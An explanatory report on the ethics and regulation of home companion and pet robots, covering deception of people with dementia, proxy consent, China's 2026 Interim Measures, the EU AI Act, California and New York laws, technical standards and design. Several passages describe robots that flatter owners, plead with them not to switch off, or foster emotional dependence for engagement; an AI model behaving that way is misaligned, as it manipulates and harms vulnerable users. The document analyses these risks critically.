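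Suppose a woman with dementia believes that a robot cat is alive. Stroking it comforts her, but her bond with it may also make her anxious about its welfare. She may be unable to give informed consent, though she can show what she likes and dislikes. Respect for her emotional needs seems to favour not correcting her belief. An engagement goal would favour her spending more hours with the cat, and perhaps giving it a hungry miaow to make her feel needed.

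Professionals disagree about such cases. For *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues (2019) interviewed 20 health professionals and researchers in Switzerland, Germany and Italy. One doctor felt that using robots deceived people and saw this as a matter of dignity. The doctor did not object to a stuffed toy, but thought that staff present Paro, the robot seal, as something else. Another interviewee saw no ethical problem with robot cats and compared them to a child's toy car. To this interviewee, the important things were that the person felt comfortable and that robots did not replace people.

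Patients and relatives have mostly been positive about robot pets. In *Exploring the perception of patients with dementia about a social robot PARO*, Hung, Gregorio and colleagues (2019) talked to ten hospital patients, whose descriptions of Paro included "it's like a buddy" and "it's a conversation piece". Neither description requires believing that Paro is alive. A relative quoted in the review *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* said it didn't matter whether a robot cat was real, because it affected their father's quality of life. In *No playing around with robots?* (2024), 67 older people, family carers and professionals in Switzerland generally agreed that Paro was appealing and beneficial. But another review, *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO*, describes people who seemed embarrassed to interact with it.

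The most detailed evidence comes from *Robotic misinformation in dementia care*, for which Persson, Thunman and colleagues (2024) spent about 100 hours in five Swedish care homes that used inexpensive robot cats and dogs. Some residents treated the robots as living animals, others as objects, and others as something in between. Neither belief reliably made people happy. Two residents laughed and barked along with a robot dog without settling what it was, while a robot cat frightened one man. A woman who thought a cat was alive worried that its miaowing meant it was hungry or in pain. She enjoyed stroking it after staff turned off the sound.

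Another resident, whom the researchers call Dora, knew at first that her cat was a robot because a care worker had told her. She later noticed that its ears felt like plastic and suggested taking it to a vet, and the care worker played along. When Dora looked more closely and realised the cat was not real, she was upset and asked, "But why are you tricking me?"

Under Swedish ethical guidance from 2014, staff should tell patients what a robot really is and what it can do. Persson and colleagues find this too rigid because it can get in the way of play and of responding to residents' feelings. Dora's reaction supports part of their argument, since a truthful introduction did not protect her for long. But it also shows the danger of playing along, because she was hurt to discover that someone had tricked her.

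*The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 22 staff from eight nursing homes in Ireland, only seven of whom had used pet robots with residents. Most supported going along with residents' beliefs about the robots, but staff also described problems. One resident kept getting up to fetch milk for her robot, although she could not walk safely alone, and became irritated when staff stopped her. Another refused to share hers. Some homes had to wean residents off a robot that was disrupting their daily routine. One care professional wanted staff to introduce the robot as a robot wherever possible, because a resident might worry that it never ate.

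The evidence supports letting the woman keep the cat while staff watch for such problems. They need not correct her every time she calls it a good boy, but they should not invent a vet's appointment or tell her that it is alive. If she seriously asks what it is, they can say gently, "It's a robot cat, and it purrs when you stroke it." Hearing this repeatedly could distress her each time, though usually much less than it would distress a widow to be told every morning that her husband is dead. If it does upset her, staff can talk about how soft the cat is without saying what it is.

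Imitating a particular person is more serious. *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* (Wangmo, Tian and colleagues, 2025) includes the account of a professional carer who got a call from the people looking after her own mother, who has dementia and was raging in the background. The carer could not leave work and would have been glad to send a Pepper robot that spoke in her voice. The robot might have calmed her mother, but it could also have made her mother believe that her daughter was there, listening and making promises. A video call or a recorded message from the daughter would offer some of the same comfort without creating that false belief.

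### Consent by proxy and dignity

When a person can no longer decide about a robot, someone else usually has to. In the 2019 interviews, professionals said a relative or legal representative should follow what the patient would have wanted. Most favoured advance directives, in which people record their wishes while they still can. But they thought later signs of distress could override earlier consent. One said carers must respect a patient's dislike of a robot as a decision in its own right.

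*Long-term care residents and staff perspectives on PARO using video-reflexive ethnography (VRE)* (Ohno, Zeid and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach used with ten residents of a Canadian care home. Relatives signed for residents who could not consent. The researchers then asked for each resident's agreement at the start of every session and again as Paro went round the group. They took the robot away from anyone who showed discomfort.

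This protects well against unwanted contact but does not settle the question of deception. A woman who reaches happily for what she believes is a cat has agreed to stroke a cat, and her smile does not show whether she would accept a robot. Her representative has to judge that separately, and may have to do so more than once, because a device that learns can change after someone has consented to it, as Wangmo and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper. They also note that buyers of consumer products often consent just by accepting terms they have not read.

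A robot pet can offend a person's dignity by treating her as a child or making a fool of her. In one of the Swedish homes, a resident named Eva rejected the robot cat as "too childish". Dora objected to being fooled. *Robots Like Me*, a 2018 paper on aged care, argues that evidence that people do not seem affected might ease concerns about deception and dignity. That argument is more convincing for distress than for dignity, because staff can laugh at a resident without her noticing. However, taking away a robot cat she loves because her visitors find it embarrassing would put their feelings ahead of hers.

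Wangmo and colleagues cite an interview study in which people with dementia generally accepted lies told in their best interest. But a lie is harder to justify if something more honest would work as well. Staff in the Canadian home said that residents liked stuffed toys as much as Paro, and that the home's cheaper robotic cats and dolls worked well. If a soft toy calms a resident just as well, the home has little reason to buy a more lifelike machine.

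### Four ways of settling a conflict

*Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 248 publications on robots in the care of older people and found no settled answer on whether benefits can justify deception, who should decide for people with cognitive impairments, or when a robot may act without consent to protect someone. It also argues that sweeping judgements are often misplaced because so much depends on the circumstances. People still need a method for weighing those circumstances, and different methods can lead to different answers.

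Suppose Ruth, a retired judge, wrote before she developed dementia that nobody should ever lie to her, however kindly. She now believes a robot cat is alive and becomes agitated when it is not there.

| Method | Main question | Likely answer for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy first | What has Ruth decided? | Tell her what the cat is, and remove it if she goes on believing it is alive |
| Balancing the principles of bioethics | Which option has the best overall balance of benefit, harm, choice and fairness? | Keep the cat and watch for distress |
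| Care ethics | What does Ruth need from the people around her? | Keep the cat as part of time spent with others |
| Reflective endorsement | What would Ruth accept if she could think clearly about her present situation? | It depends on why she wrote the instruction |

Putting autonomy first gives the firmest answer only if Ruth's written wishes count for more than what she wants now. Sorell and Draper's ranking does not determine which should prevail, because they developed it for people who can still make their own decisions.

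Boch, Ryan and colleagues balance the four traditional principles of bioethics (do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and be just) with a fifth from AI ethics, that people should be able to understand how a system works. In Ruth's case, her calm would probably outweigh a mild deception. But the principles have no fixed weights, so two conscientious nurses could apply them and disagree. Boch and colleagues do set one useful limit, that gains for anyone else, financial or otherwise, must not make the patient's care worse.

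Care ethics starts from relationships and the needs of people who depend on others, rather than general rules. The Canadian researchers used a related approach, person-centred care, which emphasises attachment, occupation, identity, comfort and inclusion. Ruth's need for comfort favours the cat, while her identity as someone who valued plain speaking favours honesty. This approach is the most likely to reveal that Ruth is agitated because nobody has visited her since Sunday. Its weakness is that busy carers may interpret her needs in whatever way makes their shift easier.

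Reflective endorsement requires Ruth's family to work out the purpose of her instruction. If she wrote it after doctors had hidden a friend's cancer diagnosis, she may have been thinking of serious medical decisions and might not have minded the cat. If she valued truth above comfort in everything, she probably would have minded it. The family could easily get this wrong or substitute their own wishes for hers. Respondents to the survey by Berridge and colleagues disagreed about a much greater deception, so her family can infer little from Ruth's age alone about what she would have accepted.

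Reflective endorsement still seems the best guide for Ruth, because it gives weight to her instruction without applying it to situations she may never have imagined. Her present reactions should limit what her family can decide for her. If she pushes the cat away, it should go, even if everyone agrees her former self would have liked it. The choice of method matters less for the singer, because all four would normally support a tactful, honest answer, since she can say what she wants and use what she learns.

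### Does culture change the answer?

To find out, researchers would need to put the same case to comparable groups of people in several countries, which none of the dementia studies above did. The 2019 interviews included only ten professionals from Switzerland, six from Italy and four from Germany, and the researchers did not present their sample as representative of any of these countries. They reported disagreement between individuals rather than between countries.

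Sweden and Ireland are only roughly comparable, but care workers in both countries often went along with residents' beliefs, even though Swedish guidance tells staff there to inform patients. A country's official position is therefore a poor guide to what its care workers do.

In *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India* (2025), 11 people with dementia each tried three robots, and an observer rated their attention and attitudes as generally positive. This is evidence that such robots can appeal to people outside richer countries. But we can't infer from it whether Indian families would accept more or less deception than Swedish ones, because the study didn't compare countries and enjoying a robot is different from accepting a lie about it.

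A robot can reasonably adapt its wording to the user's culture. In some families, "love you" is how people end a phone call, while in others it is a rare and serious statement. Blunt criticism of someone's singing may be friendly in one home and insulting in another. But these differences do not change whether the robot feels love or whether the song was in tune. Customs also vary within countries, so it is usually better to ask the user than to guess from her nationality.

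Adapting a robot to a culture also has risks. Berzuk and colleagues' example of a robot that got more help by matching people's cultural background suggests that a familiar manner can make a robot more persuasive. Leineweber and colleagues discuss the argument that robots designed around gender stereotypes, such as the gentle and subservient woman, may please older people who grew up with them but hold back social progress. Boch and colleagues recommend explaining a robot's built-in values to patients so that they can approve them before using it. This would at least prevent a designer's idea of a culture from replacing the user's own views without the user's knowledge.

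### Which conflicts remain without an engagement goal?

Some of these conflicts largely disappear once nobody is trying to get people to use the robot more. One well-worded answer can give the singer both the kindness and the accurate information she needs. Flattery looks like a serious alternative mainly because it may keep her coming back. A lonely user who wants comfort can get it from a truthful robot that takes an interest in her day and helps her call her sister.

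The remaining conflict in the runner's case is between what she wanted last month and what she wants today. Both are matters of autonomy, so ranking autonomy above the other principles does not resolve it. Two principles do conflict in the case of the user who knows that her robot cannot love her but still wants it to say every night that it does. Her autonomy favours allowing this fiction, while concern about attachment favours limiting it. They would conflict even if the robot's maker did not profit from her use of it.

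Robot pets in dementia care provide the clearest evidence that some conflicts arise even without engagement goals. The Swedish cats simply moved and made sounds when someone touched them. Nothing in Persson and colleagues' description suggests that the cats learned to hold residents' attention, yet staff still had to choose between comforting residents and being honest with them.

Care homes can also have their own reasons to favour a robot. One care professional in Koh and colleagues' study expected pet robots to help because once residents are comfortable, "your work's easier". That can benefit everyone if staff use the time saved to sit with residents, but staff can also become slower to notice that a quiet resident is lonely. A home could check for this by recording how much time staff and visitors spend with that resident before and after the robot arrives.

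## What do laws and standards require?

Among the laws relevant to home social robots, China's cover emotional dependence in the most detail. Since July 2026, China has banned companies from inducing it and from keeping users talking after they ask to stop. The European Union bans manipulation likely to cause significant harm, while California and New York mainly require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for software, but most of them probably apply to talking robots too. Technical standards address robots more directly, but they are usually voluntary.

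### China's Interim Measures

Five Chinese government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and the Measures took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a human's personality, way of thinking and communication style to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They do not cover customer service, question answering, work assistants or education unless these services also involve such interaction.

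Article 8 forbids companies from using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions. This ban would probably cover a robot that says it loves its owner and then presses her to buy things she doesn't need. The article also forbids catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships.

It is unclear whether a company breaks this second rule by doing any one of these things or only by doing all of them. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) has "and" before the last item, while Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) has "or". If "and" is correct, a regulator might have to prove that users' relationships had suffered, which has been hard to show even in controlled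 trials.

Under Article 10, companies may not make it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A company that aims only to raise daily minutes of use could say it has no such goal, even if its software has learned to plead with people to stay. But the Measures also require companies to audit their algorithms, and official safety assessments must cover how long people use a service, so regulators have grounds to ask what the software rewards. No article bans engagement goals as such, but Chen Liang, a law school dean quoted in Economic Information Daily, expects the rules to move companies away from maximising engagement.

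### Children and older people

The Measures prohibit virtual relatives, virtual partners and other "virtual intimate relationships" for minors (in China, people under 18). Other human-like services need a parent's consent for children under 14. Companies must take effective steps to recognise minors and switch them to a special mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of use, block particular characters and limit spending.

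The ban clearly covers a robot that plays a child's mother, but it may not cover one that plays a friend. Companies usually present children's robots as friends, and Article 14 does not mention friends. A regulator could treat a "best friend" who shares secrets with a child as an intimate relationship, and this broad reading would make most children's robots illegal. If the regulator decided that the ban covers only family and romance, it would apply to almost none of them.

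For older users, companies must give guidance on healthy use, display clear warnings about risks and respond promptly to questions and requests for help. These duties are lighter than those for minors, and Article 6 encourages companies to develop companionship for older people. The ban on virtual relatives does not protect older adults. A robot that imitates a daughter who lives far away could therefore be lawful, even if its user has dementia and believes her daughter is in the room.

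董 and 汪 (2026) criticise this reliance on age in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They point out that a middle-aged adult with a serious mental illness may be more vulnerable than a healthy 70-year-old, yet belongs to no group that gets special protection. They propose letting such users name a contact person, whose consent a company would need before offering emotional companionship. But this would require an adult who can make her own decisions to get someone else's permission to talk to a robot, even though 董 and 汪 say the contact should support her decisions without restricting access.

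### Reminders, exits and closures

Under Article 18, when anyone uses a service continuously for more than two hours, the company must remind them of the time, in conversation or through a pop-up window, and again every two hours. If the company notices signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must also remind the user that the replies come from AI. In the full text, only the second reminder depends on such signs, although Latham & Watkins list both as duties towards users who show them.

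A robot could easily say the time aloud, but what counts as continuous use is less clear. A woman who talks with her robot for ten minutes every hour, 14 times a day, may never hear a reminder despite 140 minutes of conversation, while someone who talks with a robot throughout one long film will hear one. If use included all the time the robot was switched on, it would have to interrupt her all day.

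Under Article 19, a user must be able to leave easily, for example by pressing a control or saying a word. The service must then stop promptly, and the company may not obstruct the user by continuing the interaction. This rule addresses the tactics that kept people talking in experiments. It would forbid a robot from begging its owner not to switch it off. If a goodbye counts as a request to leave, it would also forbid the robot from hinting that it has "one more thing" to say.

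A robot could still prolong a conversation before its owner says goodbye. It could also stop talking as soon as the owner says goodbye and start again ten minutes later, because the Measures do not regulate who speaks first. This gap matters more for robots than for chatbots, since a robot can notice its owner walking into the room.

Article 20 requires companies to tell users before ending a service, or to publish an announcement promptly if they can't give advance notice. It sets no minimum period, so a few days' warning like the one Moxie's owners received might be enough. It also doesn't require refunds or a version that works offline. Article 16 gives users the right to copy and delete their conversation records, so a family could keep what a robot had said to their child, but not necessarily the software that made it seem like the same robot.

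Article 16 also requires companies to get the user's explicit consent before passing conversation records to others, and separate consent before training models on sensitive personal information, unless the law provides otherwise. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) note in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that many companies have used the data of anyone who didn't opt out, and may have to change this practice.

### Is a robot in the home covered?

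The Measures neither name nor exclude robots. They list text, images, audio and video as ways to provide emotional interaction, but the list is open-ended. A robot that talks with its owner every evening, remembers her troubles and comforts her seems to provide the service that Article 2 describes.

The December 2025 draft covered "products or services", as 贾 and 龙 noted in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (2026), but the final text covers only services, which leaves some doubt about whether it applies to all robots. A maker might argue that a robot that runs entirely offline is a product sold without any service. This argument is much weaker if the robot relies on the company's servers. 董 and 汪 propose restoring "products" and naming AI pets as an example, which would settle most of the doubt.

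段 and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write that the rules for software and the rules for physical machines can both apply to the same robot. Their example of a physical machine with emotional interaction is a smart companion toy for children. They advise companies to ask what a product does before asking which law covers it, since a care robot with a lifelike face raises questions about emotional influence, identity and physical safety at once.

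On this approach, the Measures probably cover the U1, which has a human face and holds emotional conversations, but probably not Paro or a purring robot cat, because neither imitates the personality of a natural person. A reading robot such as Luka would be exempt as an educational service unless it also offered continuing emotional interaction. A regulator or court could interpret the Measures differently.

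In dementia care, the Measures would probably not cover the simple robot pets that some residents believe are alive, even though they cover a talking robot whose owner knows it is a machine.

It is also unclear who has to comply. The draft defined "provider", but the final text dropped the definition, and 董 and 汪 note that neither version distinguishes a company that serves users directly from one that supplies it with a language model. They suggest giving the direct provider most of the duties. A model supplier would have to secure its own technology and act if it knew, or should have known, about dangerous uses. This seems sensible for a robot that uses another company's model, because the robot's maker decides what the robot's face does when the owner says goodbye, and the supplier may never learn that its model is in a robot.

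### Ethics review and the industry initiative

In spring 2026, ten Chinese government bodies also issued measures on ethics review of AI. According to 段 and colleagues, the reviews consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Outside experts must also review some projects, including human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. 段 and colleagues think companion robots may fall into this group. Small companies can get help from official ethics centres. A company may skip the expert review if another approval process already covers ethics.

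Reviewers can still get a robot changed cheaply before launch, but at that point nobody has lived with it for a year. To catch attachment that turns into dependence, they would need to review it again after owners have used it at home.

Another Chinese draft, on "digital virtual humans", addresses the use of a real person's identity and is open for comment until 6 May 2026. As 段 and colleagues summarise it, a company would need a person's separate consent to use sensitive data for a digital copy, and would have to delete the copy if that person withdrew consent. The draft is about on-screen figures, but a robot with a real person's face and voice raises the same issue. In the case of the robot daughter, the rule would protect the daughter whose voice the company copied, but not the mother who believed the voice.

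The industry initiative of July 2026 is much less demanding than any of these laws. Gasgoo's *Saying Goodbye to "Unregulated Growth," Robot Branch Issues Proposal* (2026) describes two general requests, to uphold ethics and to cooperate on developing the industry. In Gasgoo's summary, the initiative includes no limits on emotional displays, no test for dependence and no penalties.

UBTech endorsed the initiative the same night. It promised to apply the principles throughout the U1's life, from research and design to marketing and use, and to work on ethics, privacy and quality control. These promises are about process, and an outsider could not check them without knowing what UBTech had changed.

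UBTech's adults-only rule for the U1 covers users as well as buyers, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion,’ sparking debate* (2026). On paper, this means the rules for minors don't apply to the company, but many adults live with children, who will talk to a robot in the living room. UBTech also says the U1 processes data "local-first", as Gasgoo reports. This wording allows the robot to send some data elsewhere, so it is a weaker commitment than the statement at the launch that the robot does not upload user data.

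### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, defines an AI system as machine-based and able to influence "physical or virtual environments", so it clearly covers robots. Two of its bans, in force since February 2025, are relevant to companionship:

- Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
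- Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

In both cases the system must materially distort someone's behaviour and cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

The second ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so a company cannot escape it by showing that its software learned to exploit children without anyone intending it. This is stricter than China's rule about a service's goals. However, significant harm is a high threshold. The European Parliament's standard example is a voice-activated toy that encourages children to behave dangerously. A robot that looks sad and delays a child for five minutes probably does not reach the threshold on one evening, but it might if it did so every evening and the child stopped seeing friends.

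The second ban also does not list loneliness itself as a ground. An isolated 80-year-old could rely on her age and a disabled man on his disability, but a lonely, healthy 45-year-old man would have to show that his social situation made him vulnerable in the legal sense. 董 and 汪 still prefer the EU's several grounds to China's reliance on age.

From 2 August 2026, Article 50 also requires companies to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It is obvious with most home robots, so the duty matters very little for them, although it matters a great deal for chatbots that could pass for a person. The duty does not require a robot to tell its owner that it has no feelings, even though owners are more likely to be mistaken about that than about whether it is a machine.

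European authorities can also use other laws. 段 and colleagues note that Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika 5 million euros. They add that, as of April 2026, some members of the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to classify AI companions as high-risk. Makers would then face stricter duties on testing, documentation and human oversight.

### California and New York

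California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots". These are AI systems that converse in natural language, respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. The definition has no condition about whether the system has a body. As 董 and 汪 point out, the law exempts some voice assistants in consumer devices, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. A talking companion robot would probably fail both conditions and be covered, while Paro and other robot pets that do not speak would not be covered.

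The law places limited requirements on the operator of such a robot. The operator must disclose that the robot is AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, which will seldom apply to a visible machine. The operator must also have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. It must also remind the child, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

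An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The final law requires interruptions during children's long sessions, but it still allows makers to design for longer sessions.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a continuing human-like relationship by doing all three of the following: remembering earlier conversations, asking emotional questions without prompting, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. ElliQ and similar tabletop companions seem to qualify, because they start conversations and ask how their users are. A robot that talked only when spoken to might not be covered, even if its owner was deeply attached to it.

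Operators in New York must tell all users, including adults, that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. Operators must also be able to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

| | Inducing dependence | Regular reminders | Talking home robots | Penalties |
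|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Banned, though the wording is unclear | Every two hours of continuous use, for everyone | Probably covered | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan; suspension of service |
| EU | Banned only if it involves manipulation or exploitation and significant harm is likely | None | Covered | For breaking the bans, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| California | No ban | Every three hours, for known minors | Probably covered if they sustain a relationship | Lawsuits by people harmed |
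| New York | No ban | Every three hours, for everyone | Probably covered if they meet all three conditions | Up to $15,000 a day |

American courts may add duties that these state laws leave out. In a Florida case, Character.AI argued that free speech protected its chatbot's output. At an early stage, a federal court declined to accept this and allowed claims that the app's design was defective to proceed, as 段 and colleagues describe. The ruling did not decide whether the company was liable. Product liability fits a robot even more naturally, because a robot is plainly a product. A family could argue, for instance, that making a robot look frightened at every goodbye is a design defect, but they would still have to prove that it caused harm.

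### Bills on toys

Some American legislators want protections for children that go beyond disclosure. In January 2026, California state senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, introduced SB 867, which proposed a four-year ban on making and selling toys with companion chatbots to give regulators time to write safety rules. In October 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which proposed banning AI companions for minors and requiring companies to verify users' ages.

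A toy bill covers the physical product directly, which avoids the doubt about "services" in China. But it has to define a toy, and a maker could relabel its robot as a learning device or a family assistant and sell it to the same children. A ban would remove good robots along with bad ones, and the evidence does not show that every talking toy harms children. A pause is easier to justify than a permanent ban because researchers could use the time to run the missing long trials.

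The EU has chosen slower and more general reform. Its new toy safety regulation, which applies from August 2030, requires manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health as well as physical dangers. Toys sold before then fall under the older rules and can influence children for several more years.

### What technical standards add

Technical standards explain how to do things that laws usually describe in general terms. Three are especially relevant to home social robots.

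BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, first appeared in 2016, with a second edition in 2023. It adapts the method engineers use for physical safety. Designers identify "ethical hazards", such as deception, loss of privacy and addiction, then estimate the risk and reduce it. A team building a children's robot could list "the child stays because the robot looks sad" as a hazard, replace the sad face with a cheerful wave, and test whether children leave more easily. This procedure gives teams a definite way to meet Riek and Howard's vague duty to "consider" attachment, although they still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

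IEEE 7014, a 2024 standard from the international engineers' association IEEE, sets out ethical practices for designing and using systems with emulated empathy. These systems detect, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and similar states, and may or may not have a body. The standard is the closest match to the principle about emotional needs. For the U1, such a standard would focus attention on what the robot does after it classifies its owner as sad, which an accuracy figure cannot show.

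ISO 13482 sets safety requirements for personal care robots. The 2014 edition covers mobile servants, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. It deals mainly with dangers such as collisions, falls and unsafe stopping, and excludes toys. A talking robot that sits on a table fits none of the three types well. ISO has been working on a revision that covers service robots more broadly, but a physically safe robot can still make its owner dependent on it.

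China is building its own system of standards for humanoid robots and other physical AI. The 2026 framework covers basic technology, components, whole machines, uses, safety and ethics, according to 段 and colleagues. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute says in the Economic Information Daily report that the Interim Measures still need supporting standards.

None of the three international and British standards is compulsory by itself, but a law, a regulator or a customer can give makers a reason to follow one. In the EU, a machine that follows an officially recognised safety standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, and ISO 13482 has had this status under machinery law. A care home can refuse to buy a robot unless the maker has followed BS 8611. Someone buying a robot online has less bargaining power and may never have heard of either standard.

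Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* describes a British report that recommends going beyond voluntary guidance. The report calls for regular testing and certification (especially in varied homes), a national system to monitor problems over time, and a dedicated regulator for service and assistive robots. Monitoring would be particularly useful for detecting dependence, which can take months to develop and is unlikely to show up in tests before sale.

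### Vague terms and small fines

Much of China's law depends on vague words such as "excessive". Most daily conversations fall somewhere between a robot agreeing with its owner about the weather, which is not excessive catering, and praising her decision to stop taking heart tablets, which clearly is. For example, an owner who sings poorly may hope for praise. Some vagueness is useful because a precise list of banned phrases would soon be out of date. But a cautious company may make its robot cold, while a bolder one may change nothing until a regulator objects.

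董 and 汪 also find "emotional interaction" too abstract. They suggest four signs, though a robot need not show all of them: the interaction continues over time, it adapts to a particular person, it goes beyond a task into comfort or companionship, and its main purpose is a relationship. By this test, a pill dispenser that says "well done" is a tool, while one that remembers a user's bad night and asks about it is moving towards companionship. The signs would help companies decide whether the law applies, but would not help them judge how much comfort a robot should offer.

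Fudan University researcher Xin Yanyan argues in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026) that principles must become product-design rules that companies can carry out and auditors can check. The exit rule is already close to this, because an inspector can say "stop" to a robot 100 times and count how often it falls silent, but there is no comparable test for excessive catering to users.

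The fines in the Measures are small. If no other law sets a penalty, a company that refuses to correct a problem, or whose case is serious, may be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $15,000 to $30,000) if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. One U1 Lite costs 119,800 yuan, more than the highest ordinary fine. The top fine is about 0.3 percent of the 65 million yuan that the car dealer Yongda agreed to pay for 400 robots.

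Authorities can also stop a company from registering new users or order it to end the service, which could cost it far more than these fines. Other laws may apply too, such as China's personal information law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual turnover for serious breaches. But ending a service would take the robot away from people who are attached to it, so regulators may hesitate to give that order. Larger fines would give them a better option.

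Compliance can cost more than a fine. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned that the draft could place significant new burdens on makers of companions and chatbots. Under the final text, a company must complete a safety assessment before launching any service, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that companies have completed these assessments. The Measures place no such duty on shops that sell robots, so a robot that needs no phone app could reach homes without that check.

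### Watching for dependence

A company has to notice a user's dependence before it can warn them about it. The Measures require companies to identify risks to users, calm those in extreme distress, and contact a guardian or emergency contact when someone shows clear signs of self-harm or faces a major financial loss, all while protecting privacy. A company could meet these duties most thoroughly by having its home robot analyse the owner's voice, face and conversations all day, but it would need the same information to exploit the owner.

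董 and 汪 propose extending the monitoring by assessing users' mental state before risky features start, based on questionnaires, medical documents that users choose to provide, and their behaviour. The company would repeat the assessment when a user's behaviour changed. It could not use the results for advertising or pricing, and users could appeal to a human reviewer. These safeguards are worthwhile, but someone who only wants a robot to chat to might reasonably object to a psychological assessment by the company that sells it.

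EU law, by contrast, treats emotion recognition from faces, voices and other biometric data as high-risk and bans it in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot that closely monitors its owner for signs of dependence could therefore help the manufacturer comply with the law in China but create extra legal duties in the EU.

Less intrusive signs, such as hours of use, conversations after midnight and failed attempts to stop, may be enough for a robot to decide when to give a reminder. It can count these without judging the user's mood, and can keep the counts on the device. These counts will miss some dependent people and wrongly flag others, since a contented widower may also talk to the robot for three hours a day. A robot should therefore need much stronger evidence to contact someone else than to give the user a reminder.

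### Protection and disclosure

Xin's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), which is based on the draft Measures, compares the outlooks of American and Chinese law. In her account, American law treats AI as a neutral tool and lets adults decide what relationship they want with it, intervening only for extreme dangers such as suicide, while Chinese law assumes that users are vulnerable and actively protects their social relationships.

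The American approach leaves adults free to enjoy a robot that others find foolish, without a company judging whether they have enough friends. But its main tool is telling users that they are dealing with a machine, which most robot owners already know. 段 and colleagues expect this knowledge to make dependence significantly less likely. The chatbot trials cast doubt on that, because people who knew they were using ChatGPT still reported some emotional dependence on it.

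The Chinese approach addresses both dependence and the design choices that may cause it, but it has drawbacks besides paternalism. The article that bans inducing dependence also bans content that violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the official term for unwelcome accounts of the past. These rules apply even to a robot in a private home. An owner who welcomes protection from manipulation may not want her robot to restrict which political opinions it will discuss.

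A legislator could adopt China's requirements for easy exit, advance notice of closure and the right to copy one's data, which are the parts of its law that depend least on judging a user's mind or opinions. All three give users more control, and would fit American ideas about choice as well as Chinese ideas about protection. California's and New York's AI companion laws require none of them. China's ban on inducing dependence would be harder to adopt, because it needs a regulator that can tell a comforting robot from a manipulative one, and courts that can check the regulator.

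## How can a robot be designed to help without fostering dependence?

A robot is less likely to foster dependence if it is easy to stop using, doesn't claim feelings it lacks and regularly encourages its user to spend time with other people. Most of the design measures for this are inexpensive, and some have indirect support from chatbot trials or short robot studies. But no published trial seems to have compared dependence between households given a robot with these features and households given an ordinary companion robot.

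### A less human-like robot

A robot with a simple face, or none, gives its owner fewer social cues, so she should be less inclined to think it has feelings. But people also name their robot vacuum cleaners, so the effect is probably limited.

Prescott and Robillard (2022) warn in *Designing Socially Assistive Robots* that removing emotional cues could make useful robots less engaging, so that fewer people would use them. They add that people with Alzheimer's disease tend to keep their ability to process emotion longer than their other mental abilities. A smile or a soft sound may therefore be the clearest signal a robot can give them. This means a plain design suits a healthy adult who wants reminders better than it suits someone with dementia.

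Prescott and Robillard would keep human-like features but make sure they don't mislead users. For example, a home robot could visibly "wake up" whenever its sensors switch on. Its behaviour should also match its words. A robot that says it cares about its user and wants to help should recognise her, remember past encounters and anticipate some of her needs, which few robots could do in 2022. Designers should not have a robot say this until it can do these things.

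### Plain statements about what the robot is

A robot can explain what it is when its owner sets it up, answer truthfully whenever she asks, or remind her at intervals that it is not a person. New York law requires repeated reminders. The argument for them is that people forget they are talking to a machine, or that remembering it makes them less attached.

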